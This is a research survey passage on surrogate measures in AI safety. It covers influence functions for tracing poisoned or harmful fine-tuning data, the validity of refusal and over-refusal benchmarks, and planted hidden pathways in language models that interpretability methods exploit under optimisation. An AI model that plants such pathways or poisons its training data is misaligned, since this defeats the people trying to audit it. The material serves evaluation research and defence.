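*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) shows that the derivative of the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF) at ε = 0 is exactly the influence formula, with the Hessian replaced by a standard substitute, the generalised Gauss–Newton matrix, plus damping. This derivation does not require the trained model to be at a minimum, and the damped matrix always has an inverse.

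The PBRF and the effect of leave-one-out retraining can differ greatly, even when the model only estimates the mean of ten numbers. Suppose the numbers are nine zeros and a ten, and training starts at 0 and stops halfway to the minimum, at 0.5. Without the ten, the same procedure would stay at 0, so the leave-one-out effect is −0.5. With no damping, the PBRF gives −1.06 and the influence formula gives −0.95, which is close to the PBRF but almost twice the effect of retraining.

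### Which uses survive the change of target

Researchers can compute the new target, the PBRF, by optimising from the finished model, and use the result to check whether a faster approximation is accurate. Before, when an influence estimate disagreed with retraining, they could not easily tell whether the approximation was bad or whether even an accurate influence calculation would differ from retraining.

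However, the PBRF depends on the damping term λ, which researchers often choose for numerical convenience, and λ can change which example ranks first. Suppose the gradients of two training examples have dot products of 10 and 1 with the test gradient. The first gradient lies along a direction with curvature 1, and the second along a direction with curvature 0.01. Without damping, the ratio of their scores is 10 to 100. With λ = 1, it is 5 to 0.99, so the order reverses.

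Whether the PBRF is good enough depends on how it is used. Someone who plans to remove data and retrain needs to know the effect of retraining, as does someone who claims that a document caused a behaviour. The PBRF could still help find mislabelled or poisoned examples, since the scores only have to rank suspicious examples near the top of a list for a person to inspect. Bae and colleagues argue that most of the original uses of influence functions are of this second kind.

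Koh and Liang had early successes with such searches. They flipped 10% of the labels in a collection of emails, and found that inspecting the most influential emails first repaired the data faster than inspecting those with the highest loss. They also trained a model of hospital readmissions on data in which they had deliberately left only four children. When the model made an error about another child, those four records were 30 to 40 times as influential on the error as the next most influential record. Both models were logistic regressions, for which influence functions approximate retraining well, so neither case shows that the PBRF alone is enough for such searches.

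The evidence from language models is less encouraging. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, fine-tuned Llama 2 on 20 harmful examples mixed with 230 harmless ones. The model then complied with about 90% of harmful test requests, compared with 0.5% after fine-tuning on harmless data alone, so the harmful examples as a group caused the change. Yet three influence methods ranked a harmful example first for only 0.1% to 7.3% of test requests, while a random choice would pick one 8% of the time. Comparing the model's internal representations of the examples and the request ranked a harmful example first 97.7% of the time.

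Part of the problem may be the choice to measure the effect of removing a single example. The study counted every harmful example as influential without removing any of them individually. If each of the 20 examples teaches roughly the same thing, removing one may change almost nothing, just as disabling one input of an OR network may not change its output. A leave-one-out score near zero would then be correct but useless for tracing the behaviour, and even perfect retraining experiments on single examples would miss the cause.

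### Comparing predictions with retrained models

In the most common test, researchers choose many random subsets of the training data and train a model without each one. They predict the effect of each removal by adding up the scores of the removed examples. The *linear datamodeling score* is the rank correlation between the predicted and actual changes, averaged over test inputs.

Random variation between training runs limits this score. If this noise has the same variance as the true effects of the removals, even a method that predicts every average effect perfectly will reach a correlation of only about 0.71. A low score can therefore result from noise, a bad method, or both.

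*MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) avoids this limit by fixing the starting parameters, the order of the data and every other source of randomness. It estimates how one particular training run would have ended with different data. The method works backwards through every training step and adds up each example's contribution to the final result, instead of using the curvature at the end of training. In tests that removed random 1% subsets of the training data, it scored 0.96 on an image network and 0.97 on the language model Gemma-2B. The older methods scored about 0.25 on the image network and no better than chance on Gemma-2B.

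This is strong evidence that a derivative can predict the effect of removing data, and that the errors of older methods in these tests came mainly from their approximations. The method becomes less accurate as the removed share grows towards 20%, and it requires smooth training, in which small changes in an example's weight have well-behaved effects. Predicting what a new run would do also requires averaging over several runs with different randomness.

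Each test input also requires three to five times as much computation as training the model. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (Chen, Golubovic et al., 2026) reduces this computation by measuring weighted combinations of test inputs in a single backward pass and approximately reconstructing the separate scores. With a limited number of passes, its methods did better than the existing alternatives on an image network and a language model with 92 million parameters.

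*LoRIF* (Li, Le and colleagues, 2026) introduces a more efficient form of influence functions and compares influence scores with the measured effects of removing single examples. The researchers trained GPT-2 small on 1,024 text sequences, then retrained it without each of 50 randomly chosen sequences in turn. They repeated this with 50 random seeds, for 2,550 training runs in total, and averaged over the seeds. The mean rank correlation between predicted and actual effects was 0.36 for an existing method and 0.40 for the new one. The scores partly predict the effects of retraining, but they are too inaccurate to establish what a particular sequence did.

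The rankings were useful for choosing groups. Removing the 128 text blocks with the highest scores for a test text, out of a corpus of 232,585, raised the model's perplexity on that text by 0.87 on average. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts a text. Removing the 128 lowest-scoring blocks reduced it by 0.07. These averages cover only ten test texts. Removing larger groups had larger effects, but it also shortened training, which makes those effects harder to interpret.

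Averaging over seeds can hide changes that matter to a developer. Suppose a model gives harmful answers 5% of the time after every training run. If leaving out one example made the rate 0% after half of the runs and 10% after the rest, the average effect would be zero. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) therefore defines influence as a change in the whole distribution of results. In a small regression task, the example whose removal changed the distribution most was not the one whose removal changed the average most. The paper also proves that, under certain assumptions, influence functions approximate differentiation through a long training run, even when the loss has more than one minimum. This gives influence functions a justification besides the PBRF, though the approximation isn't guaranteed to hold for an ordinary training run.

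### Relevant examples and influential examples

*Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) distinguishes between retraining-based tests and retrieval tests, which check whether a method ranks known supporting examples first. Retrieval tests take less compute, but the examples people expect to matter may not be the ones that affect the model.

Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, combined the two approaches. They trained GPT-2-type models on a full corpus and on a copy without the sentences that showed a given property, such as a point of grammar or a fact. They then took test cases that only the full model got right and checked whether influence functions pointed to the removed sentences. On average they did, but the share of removed sentences among the ten sentences ranked most influential varied widely, from at most 30% for reflexives such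 as "himself" to 86% for sentences beginning with "there are" and similar phrases. For facts it was at most 35%. A keyword search found the reflexives perfectly, though it did worse than the best influence method on most other properties.

Some of the apparent misses may be real influences. "The boy hurt his knee" contains no reflexive, but it could still help a model learn "the boy hurt himself". For facts from Wikipedia, 66% of the top-ranked sentences mentioned only one of the fact's two names, and 19% mentioned both. Removing the supporting sentences lowered accuracy on the facts only from 20.5% to 17.3%, so the model evidently learned many facts in other ways. Other misses probably come from the method. Sindlinger and colleagues scaled all gradients to the same length, which favours very short texts such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." They trained with only one random seed, so they could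 not measure how much the rankings vary between runs.

The difference between relevance and influence also helps explain why comparing internal representations worked so well for finding harmful data. *LoRIF* tested this kind of search on OLMo-3-7B. A judge model rated the retrieved examples as more relevant (2.83 out of 5) than those from an existing influence method (2.49). But training for one more step on them raised the probability of the target output much less, by 0.144 compared with 0.546 on the paper's scale. Similarity search may be the better tool for finding planted examples that resemble a known harmful output, but the examples it finds did not necessarily cause that output. The extra training step is a surrogate too, since it measures the effect of seeing an example again rather than never having seen it.

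Influence functions can sometimes find training examples that similarity search misses. In the same model, two influence methods repeatedly gave the top rank to a fine-tuning example in which the assistant complies with a disguised request for a hateful monologue, even though the test prompts were about other sensitive subjects, such as the psychological effects of verbal abuse. Similarity search did not return this example. A developer could retrain without it to find out whether it affects the model's responses.

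Tracing a behaviour also requires a suitable way to measure it. Most studies use the loss on a particular output, which reflects the output's topic and wording as well as any harmful trait. *Concept Influence* (2026) allows any differentiable measure instead. Sindlinger and colleagues report that measures based on a concept recover examples of the trait more directly than the loss does. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), a study of grammar, interprets its scores as the finished model's response to giving a sentence more weight. It does not claim that the scores predict the effect of retraining, which its method would not support.

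If a model learns from the results of its own actions, then without an early example it might have acted differently and collected different data afterwards. A calculation on a fixed record of the data leaves out these later changes, so even exact retraining on that record would be the wrong reference. *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (2026) therefore includes them in the effect to be estimated.

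## How to test a surrogate

Medicine has more experience with surrogates than AI safety does, because many outcomes doctors care about take years to observe. A *surrogate endpoint* is an earlier or easier measurement that stands in for such an outcome in a trial. For example, blood pressure works as a surrogate for heart attacks and strokes. Lowering it brings a patient no immediate benefit (Ellenberg, 1993, *Surrogate endpoints*), but trials have amply shown that it reduces both. A new blood-pressure drug therefore only has to lower blood pressure to succeed in a trial.

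### Drugs that improved the surrogate and raised deaths

Heart attack survivors are more likely to die suddenly if they have extra heartbeats that start in the ventricles, the heart's main pumping chambers. Drugs that suppress these beats therefore seemed likely to save lives. Researchers tested this in the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial. They gave 2,309 patients one of three drugs, then randomly assigned the 1,727 whose extra beats were suppressed to stay on their drug or switch to a placebo.

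Two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide, killed people. The trial's *Preliminary report* (1989) found that after an average of ten months, 56 of 730 patients taking them had died, compared with 22 of 725 on placebo, and the researchers stopped that part of the study. *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (1991) gave the final count as 63 of 755 compared with 26 of 743. Irregular heartbeats, which the drugs should have prevented, killed 43 patients on the drugs and 16 on placebo. Every patient in the comparison had already responded to a drug, so a failure to improve the surrogate can't explain the extra deaths, and the researchers did not know what caused them.

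In the same year as the preliminary report, the statistician Ross Prentice proposed a definition of a valid surrogate. As *Informed decision‐making* explains, a test of whether a treatment affects the surrogate must also be a valid test of whether it affects the real outcome. His main criterion, applied to deaths, is

risk of death given the surrogate and the treatment = risk of death given the surrogate alone.

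Once doctors know the surrogate, knowing which treatment the patient received should tell them nothing more about the risk.

A surrogate can meet Prentice's criterion for one drug and be useless for another. Suppose half the patients have damaged heart muscle, which causes extra beats and a 10% risk of death. The other half have no extra beats and a 2% risk, so the overall risk is 6%. Drug A heals the damage in half the affected patients. Their extra beats stop, their risk falls to 2%, and the overall risk falls to 4%. Extra beats meet the criterion here because patients who have them face a 10% risk and patients who don't face a 2% risk, with or without the drug. Drug B stops everyone's extra beats but leaves the damage. The surrogate predicts an overall risk of 2%, but the actual risk is still 6%.

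The extra beats in this example predict death only because the damage causes both. *Bayesian meta‐analytical methods to incorporate multiple surrogate endpoints in drug development process* warns that Prentice's criteria do not account for such common causes. Later guidance, *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial protocols (SPIRIT-Surrogate)*, calls the criteria conceptually important but of limited practical use.

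If drug B also had a side effect that killed one patient in a hundred, it would improve the surrogate and raise deaths to about 7%. *Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk* describes this pattern as the *surrogate paradox*: a treatment improves the surrogate, and a better surrogate goes with a better outcome, yet the treatment makes the outcome worse. The epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele, whose work is reviewed in *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease*, identified three ways this can happen. The treatment may affect the outcome directly, as the side effect does. The surrogate and the outcome may share a cause, as the extra beats and deaths do. Or the treatment may improve the surrogate mainly in people whose outcome doesn't depend on it. For example, a drug might lower a protein by 2 units in 90 patients whom the protein doesn't affect and raise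 it by 1 unit in 10 patients whom it harms. The average would fall by 1.7 units, but the only patients whose risk changed would be worse off.

Cancer researchers ask for two kinds of evidence for a surrogate: a correlation between surrogate and outcome in individual patients, and a comparison of many trials to see whether treatments that improve the surrogate more also improve the outcome more. According to *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis*, time without a relapse meets this standard as a surrogate for survival after surgery for colon cancer and several other cancers. In most advanced solid tumours, neither tumour shrinkage nor time without progression has met it.

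In AI safety, a new defence or training method corresponds to the drug in a clinical trial. A correlation between surrogate and target across existing models, like one across patients, doesn't establish that changing the surrogate will change the target. To establish that, researchers have to change models in several different ways and measure both the surrogate and the target each time.

### What safety benchmarks measure

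Doctors can eventually check a surrogate by counting deaths, but safety benchmarks stand in for properties such as bias that have no agreed direct measurement to check a score against. Psychologists have the same problem with intelligence and anxiety, so they ask about *construct validity*, meaning whether a test measures the concept it is supposed to measure. *Convergent* evidence is agreement between different tests of the same concept. *Discriminant* evidence is weaker agreement between tests of different concepts, even when the tests share a format. If two anxiety questionnaires agree closely with each other but just as closely with a vocabulary test, both may be measuring how well people read.

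In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks to look for both kinds of evidence. They dropped eight benchmarks that barely separated the models or depended too much on the exact format of the answers, then grouped the rest by concept and compared their rankings of the models. Capability benchmarks for the same concept mostly agreed. Benchmarks for bias, for refusing harmful requests and for detecting unsafe content often did not, and many pairs had correlations near or below zero. A developer's choice of bias benchmark can therefore affect which of two models counts as less biased.

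The way a benchmark is scored also affected the rankings. Rankings for racial bias and gender bias from the same benchmark agreed more than rankings for gender bias from two different benchmarks. When Desai and colleagues separated benchmarks scored by a language model from the rest, a shared scoring method predicted agreement, but a shared concept did not. Several safety scores may therefore improve together because one kind of judge scores the model's new style more highly.

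BBQ, a benchmark of social bias, fails the test of discriminant validity. Its accuracy score correlated more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks, by 0.15 on average (95% interval 0.07 to 0.23). In one item, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the question is which of them is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell, and a model might answer "John" because it is biased or because it reasons badly. BBQ accuracy is often the only bias score that companies report for a new model. Benchmarks of over-refusal, which check whether a model turns down harmless requests, did much better. Their scores correlated negatively with refusal scores, as they should if cautious models refuse more of everything. Scores on one of them, OR-Bench, resembled scores on the other over-refusal benchmarks far more than they resembled scores on any capability benchmark.

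Desai and colleagues caution that low agreement does not prove a benchmark is bad, because bias may be several things. They also did not remove the effect of general ability, which could make unrelated benchmarks agree.

*Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (Stewart, Botter and colleagues, 2026) examines one score more closely. HELM Safety, a public set of benchmarks from Stanford, includes four datasets that seem to measure whether a model declines harmful requests. On three of them, models passed 92% to 94% of items on average, which leaves too little variation to analyse. The fourth, HarmBench, had a pass rate of 67% across 81 models.

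If HarmBench measured a single tendency to refuse, one score per model and the difficulty of each item should be enough to predict which models pass which items. On answers held back from the fitting, the best predictor of this kind gave the actual results a typical probability of about 72%. Giving each model separate scores for direct requests, requests set in a longer context and requests for copyrighted text raised this to 77%. The copyright items differed most from the rest. Whether a model reproduces a song lyric probably depends largely on whether it memorised the lyric, which has little to do with declining to help build a weapon. Without those items, a second score per model raised the typical probability only from about 75% to 76%, so a single score may lose little information about the remaining requests.

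Counting copyright items and other items in one score can still hide large differences between models. Of the 398 usable items, 100 concern copyright. A model that reproduces every protected text but refuses all the other requests passes 298 items, or 75%. A model that refuses every copyright request but complies with 100 of the others gets the same score.

Stewart and colleagues also compared OpenAI and Anthropic models with the same estimated ability to refuse. If the score measured only that ability, the two groups should pass each item equally often, but their pass rates differed on 13 items. When the researchers matched models separately within each type of request, only one difference remained. Much of the apparent difference between developers may therefore come from combining different types of request in one score. However, the finer matching could also hide real differences, and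 the comparison included only 21 OpenAI and 11 Anthropic models.

*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that only 38% grounded their definitions or measurements in an established framework, regulation or social standard. It describes how benchmarks turn an abstract idea of safety into prompts, then reduce the model's answers to a number. Each step is a substitution that needs testing. The review also found that 79% of the benchmarks relied mainly on pass rates, which count a mild insult and a usable weapon recipe equally and ignore how often people ask for either.

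Yu and colleagues suggest multiplying a model's failure rate on each kind of request by how common that kind is. Claude 3 Haiku failed to refuse 2.2% of a benchmark's self-harm requests and 15.2% of its sexual ones, a sevenfold difference. In a collection of real conversations, 0.05% of requests were about self-harm and 5.93% were sexual. The formula therefore gives about one failure per 90,000 conversations for self-harm and one per 110 for sexual content, about an 800-fold difference. The paper's own table gives a smaller figure for sexual content, which doesn't follow from its formula. The estimate also assumes that real requests are as hard to refuse as the benchmark's, and that assumption needs testing too.

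### Identities and known answers

When the target has a mathematical definition, researchers can test a surrogate more directly. The least demanding test uses an identity, a relationship that the target must satisfy whatever its value. Song and Ermon used one when they checked whether estimates of mutual information doubled for two independent images instead of one. Failing such a test proves that the estimate is wrong somewhere, but passing doesn't prove that it is right, because an identity constrains how values relate without fixing any of them. A program that always reported zero would pass all three of Song and Ermon's tests, and so would one that reported twice the true value.

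A *known-answer test* calibrates a surrogate by applying it to cases where the true value is built in or can be computed exactly. These cases tend to be simple, and may lack the feature that makes the surrogate fail in practice.

Researchers who look for circuits in language models often test their methods on networks compiled by Tracr, a program that turns short pieces of code into the weights of a transformer. They know exactly what each component of a compiled network does. Vaidyanathan and colleagues examined all 129 Tracr programs in a public collection and measured the interaction that makes noising and denoising disagree in real models. In 99 programs, the interaction was below 0.00001 for every component and every pair of inputs they tested. In the other 30, it was zero in nearly half of the cases where patching a component changed the output.

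The compiler's design explains this. Tracr stores each variable of the program in its own part of the residual stream, and each operation reads only the variables it needs. Patching one variable therefore affects only the operations that use it. An interaction can arise only if one of those operations also uses another variable that differs between the two prompts, for example when it compares two counts. Otherwise the effects of patching different variables add together, which rarely happens in a trained network.

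A method that fails to separate a component's own effect from its interactions can therefore get a perfect score on 77% of these programs and still give misleading rankings in GPT-2. The Tracr networks are still useful for catching programming errors, but they can't show that a method handles interactions correctly. Before relying on a known-answer test, researchers should check that a method with the suspected flaw would fail it.

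### Hidden pathways in real language models

In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) built a known-answer test that keeps the complexity of a trained model. Patching can produce the expected answer through a dormant pathway that the model never uses on natural inputs, as in the copying network of Makelov and colleagues. Nobody knows which patches do this in an ordinary model, so Liu and Chen planted such pathways.

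The experiments used GPT-2 small, two Pythia models with 1.4 and 6.9 billion parameters, and Qwen2.5-7B. The models had to choose between "is" and "are" after phrases like "The keys near the cabinet" in one task, and between "he" and "she" after phrases like "The king from Paris said that" in the other. Each planted unit measures the model's internal state along one direction and stays at zero until the value exceeds the highest that any test prompt produces, so the units change nothing when the model runs normally. Some patches push the value past this threshold, and the units then add to the evidence for one of the answers.

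There were four kinds of pathway. The first used new units that are normally silent, the second drove one existing neuron, and the third spread the same push over 64 neurons. In each of these, at least one unit behaved in a way it never does on natural prompts. The fourth spread the push over 128 neurons and kept each within its natural range, so only the combination was unusual.

Switching the pathways off gives the correct label for every patch. If a patch produces the intended answer with the pathways on but not with them off, it succeeded through the wrong mechanism. Liu and Chen ran 1,405,500 patches in 928 configurations to find out which measurements could identify these false successes without switching the pathways off.

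The obvious candidate is the patched state's distance from natural states. Liu and Chen tried the distance to the nearest natural state and the distance to a flat surface fitted through the 30 nearest ones (local PCA). They also tried rerunning the patched model while keeping each later neuron within its range in natural runs with the same answer, then measuring how much the evidence for that answer (the logit difference) fell. If the logit difference falls from 6 to 1, and 4 is typical for natural prompts, the score is (6 − 1)/4 = 1.25. A stricter version first moves the later activations towards natural combinations.

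The table gives each measurement's AUROC for telling false successes from genuine ones, where 0.5 is chance.

| Model and task | Local-PCA distance, all pathways | Range test, first three kinds | Range test, within natural range | Stricter test, within natural range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, he/she | 0.35–0.46 | 0.83–0.87 | 0.54 | 0.57 |
| GPT-2, is/are | 0.39–0.47 | 0.96–1.00 | 0.94 | 0.90 |
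| Pythia-1.4B, he/she | 0.25–0.38 | 0.82–0.88 | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| Pythia-1.4B, is/are | 0.47–0.54 | 0.88–0.93 | 0.65 | 0.83 |
| Pythia-6.9B, he/she | 0.34–0.43 | 0.82–0.87 | 0.59 | 0.73 |
| Pythia-6.9B, is/are | 0.54–0.62 | 0.90–0.92 | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, he/she | 0.21–0.32 | 0.89–0.94 | 0.39 | 0.48 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, is/are | 0.20–0.26 | 0.96 | 0.63 | 0.85 |

On the he/she task, both distances performed below chance for every model and every kind of pathway, because the false successes were closer to natural states than the genuine ones were. Liu and Chen suggest that a small, ordinary-looking change is enough to trigger a planted pathway, while changing the answer through the model's own mechanism often takes a larger change. Reversing the measurement would not fix the problem, because on the is/are task the distances were near or slightly above chance in the Pythia models.

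The distances would have looked much better in a less careful evaluation that included patches that failed to change the answer. With silent units in GPT-2 on the he/she task, local PCA scored 0.75 at finding patches that depended mostly on a planted pathway when the comparison included these failed patches. It scored 0.38 among successful patches, which are the ones researchers use as evidence.

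The range test's high scores on the first three kinds of pathway are limited evidence that it works, because it searches for neurons outside their natural range and those pathways consist of such neurons. For the silent units, forcing neurons back into range is almost the same operation as switching the pathway off. Liu and Chen acknowledge this and treat these results as a sanity check. Pathways that stay within range are the harder and more informative case. For those pathways, the stricter test helped in most settings, but on the he/she task in Qwen no measurement was reliably better than chance.

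Results from single configurations were also unstable. When Liu and Chen repeated one configuration on a different graphics processor, the number of false successes fell from 246 to 66 and the range test's score fell from 0.86 to 0.76. Averages over many configurations are more trustworthy, and for the three larger models they changed little between random seeds.

### Bounds from both sides

Researchers can sometimes find upper and lower bounds on the target without knowing its exact value. For the distance to the nearest adversarial example, a successful attack gives an upper bound and a robustness certificate gives a lower bound. For privacy loss, a proof gives the upper bound and an audit gives the lower bound. If the two bounds are close, neither can be far from the true value. This holds only if both bounds are valid and describe the same quantity. Privacy audits and proofs often assume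 different attackers, so their bounds may not be comparable. If the bounds are estimated from samples and each fails at most 5% of the time, both hold at least 90% of the time.

A wide gap is also informative, because it shows how much depends on assumptions. Suppose that in a randomised trial, half of the patients given a drug survive, and so do half of those not given it. The drug may have done nothing to anyone, or it may have saved half of the patients who took it and killed the other half. The trial can't distinguish these cases, because nobody can observe the same patient both with and without the drug. To deal with this uncertainty, *A Distributionally Robust Framework for Safe and Generalizable Utilization of Surrogate Markers* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) proposes using a surrogate in whatever way does best in the worst case consistent with the data. If the data can't rule out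 that the surrogate is misleading, the method gives it little or no weight.

AI researchers have an advantage here because they can copy a model, run it on the same prompt with and without a change, and observe both outcomes. This removes the ambiguity for edits to a finished model, but not for training runs that differ in their random choices.

A failure rate on difficult prompts can overstate the average risk in deployment, so it isn't necessarily a lower bound on that risk. Yu and colleagues suggest treating a benchmark's failure rate as one, but they also calculate that a 15.2% failure rate on sexual requests corresponds to failures in fewer than 1% of conversations. Each failure does show that the worst case is at least as bad as what the benchmark found.

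### Searching for counterexamples

Searching for counterexamples means looking for cases where the surrogate is good but the target is bad. One clear case is enough to refute a guarantee, as adaptive attacks have done for many defences. Few safety benchmarks search for such cases. Yu and colleagues reviewed 210 benchmarks and classified 170 as testing only risks that researchers already understood, mostly with fixed prompts. Another 33 looked for new forms of anticipated risks, and two looked for risks that nobody had foreseen.

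The value of an unsuccessful search depends on how likely it was to find a flaw if one existed. Suppose a tester thinks there is a 50% chance that a certain flaw exists. If the search finds such flaws 90% of the time, a clean result lowers the probability to 9%. If it finds them 2.6% of the time, the probability is still 49%. Testers can estimate the detection rate with a *positive control*, in which they plant flaws of a known kind and count how many the search finds.

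Liu and Chen did this when they looked for natural hidden pathways in unmodified models. They flagged a successful patch if forcing later neurons into their natural range removed more than a typical natural margin. They never flagged more than 0.8% of the ordinary patches that succeeded. They then used distributed alignment search (DAS) but barred it from the directions most likely to carry the genuine signal. In the larger Pythia model, with the fewest directions barred, this restricted search succeeded 2,232 times, and they flagged none of those successes.

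The positive control shows how far to trust that zero. In models with planted pathways, the same threshold caught 80% to 94% of false successes when some neuron left its natural range, but at most 2.6% when every neuron stayed within range. In the larger Pythia model, it caught one of 1,182 within-range cases. The zero is good evidence against pathways that push a neuron out of range on these tasks, but the search could have missed hundreds that keep every neuron within range.

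Qwen's results were different, with the threshold flagging 49 of 154 restricted successes on the is/are task and 10 of 71 on the he/she task. These may be the first natural examples of the problem in Liu and Chen's data, but Liu and Chen can't confirm this without a switch to turn the suspected pathways off. Forcing neurons into range can also make later layers compensate, which distorts the measurement. Such a flag is best used to choose which results to inspect before anyone relies on them.

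### Rechecking after optimisation

The tests described so far assess a surrogate before developers optimise for a high score on it. Once they do, an earlier pass may no longer hold because of Goodhart's law.

Liu and Chen could measure this effect because they knew which successes were false. They trained DAS on models that contained planted pathways, rewarding it only for producing the intended answer. On the he/she task, with the three kinds of pathway that push neurons out of range, 81% to 100% of its successes depended mostly on a planted pathway. DAS could have used the model's own mechanism, but the planted one was easier to use. When they barred DAS from the genuine signal, it still succeeded in 8% to 26% of cases on average, and most of those successes were false. From the success rate alone, a researcher would have concluded that the network stores gender where it does not.

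The strength of the natural signal affected the results. On the is/are task, those pathways accounted for at most 7% of DAS's successes in GPT-2, but between 47% and 76% in Qwen. A recheck on a small model would therefore have been a poor way to predict the results on a larger one.

Liu and Chen also tested a remedy on GPT-2, penalising DAS when activations in later layers moved away from natural ones. On the he/she task, the share of successes that depended mostly on a planted pathway fell from at least 98.5% to under 5%, while the overall success rate fell only from 94–98% to 87–89%. The penalty is itself a surrogate, and DAS was now optimising it, so a low penalty would have been weak evidence that the remedy worked. The convincing evidence came from switching the pathways off, a test that played no part in the training.

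The same remedy failed when DAS could not use the genuine signal. DAS succeeded less often, but at least 92% of its remaining successes were still false. A recheck therefore covers only the optimiser, constraints and amount of optimisation that researchers tried, and they need to repeat it when any of these changes. They also need to keep at least one measurement of the target out of both training and model selection, as an independent check.
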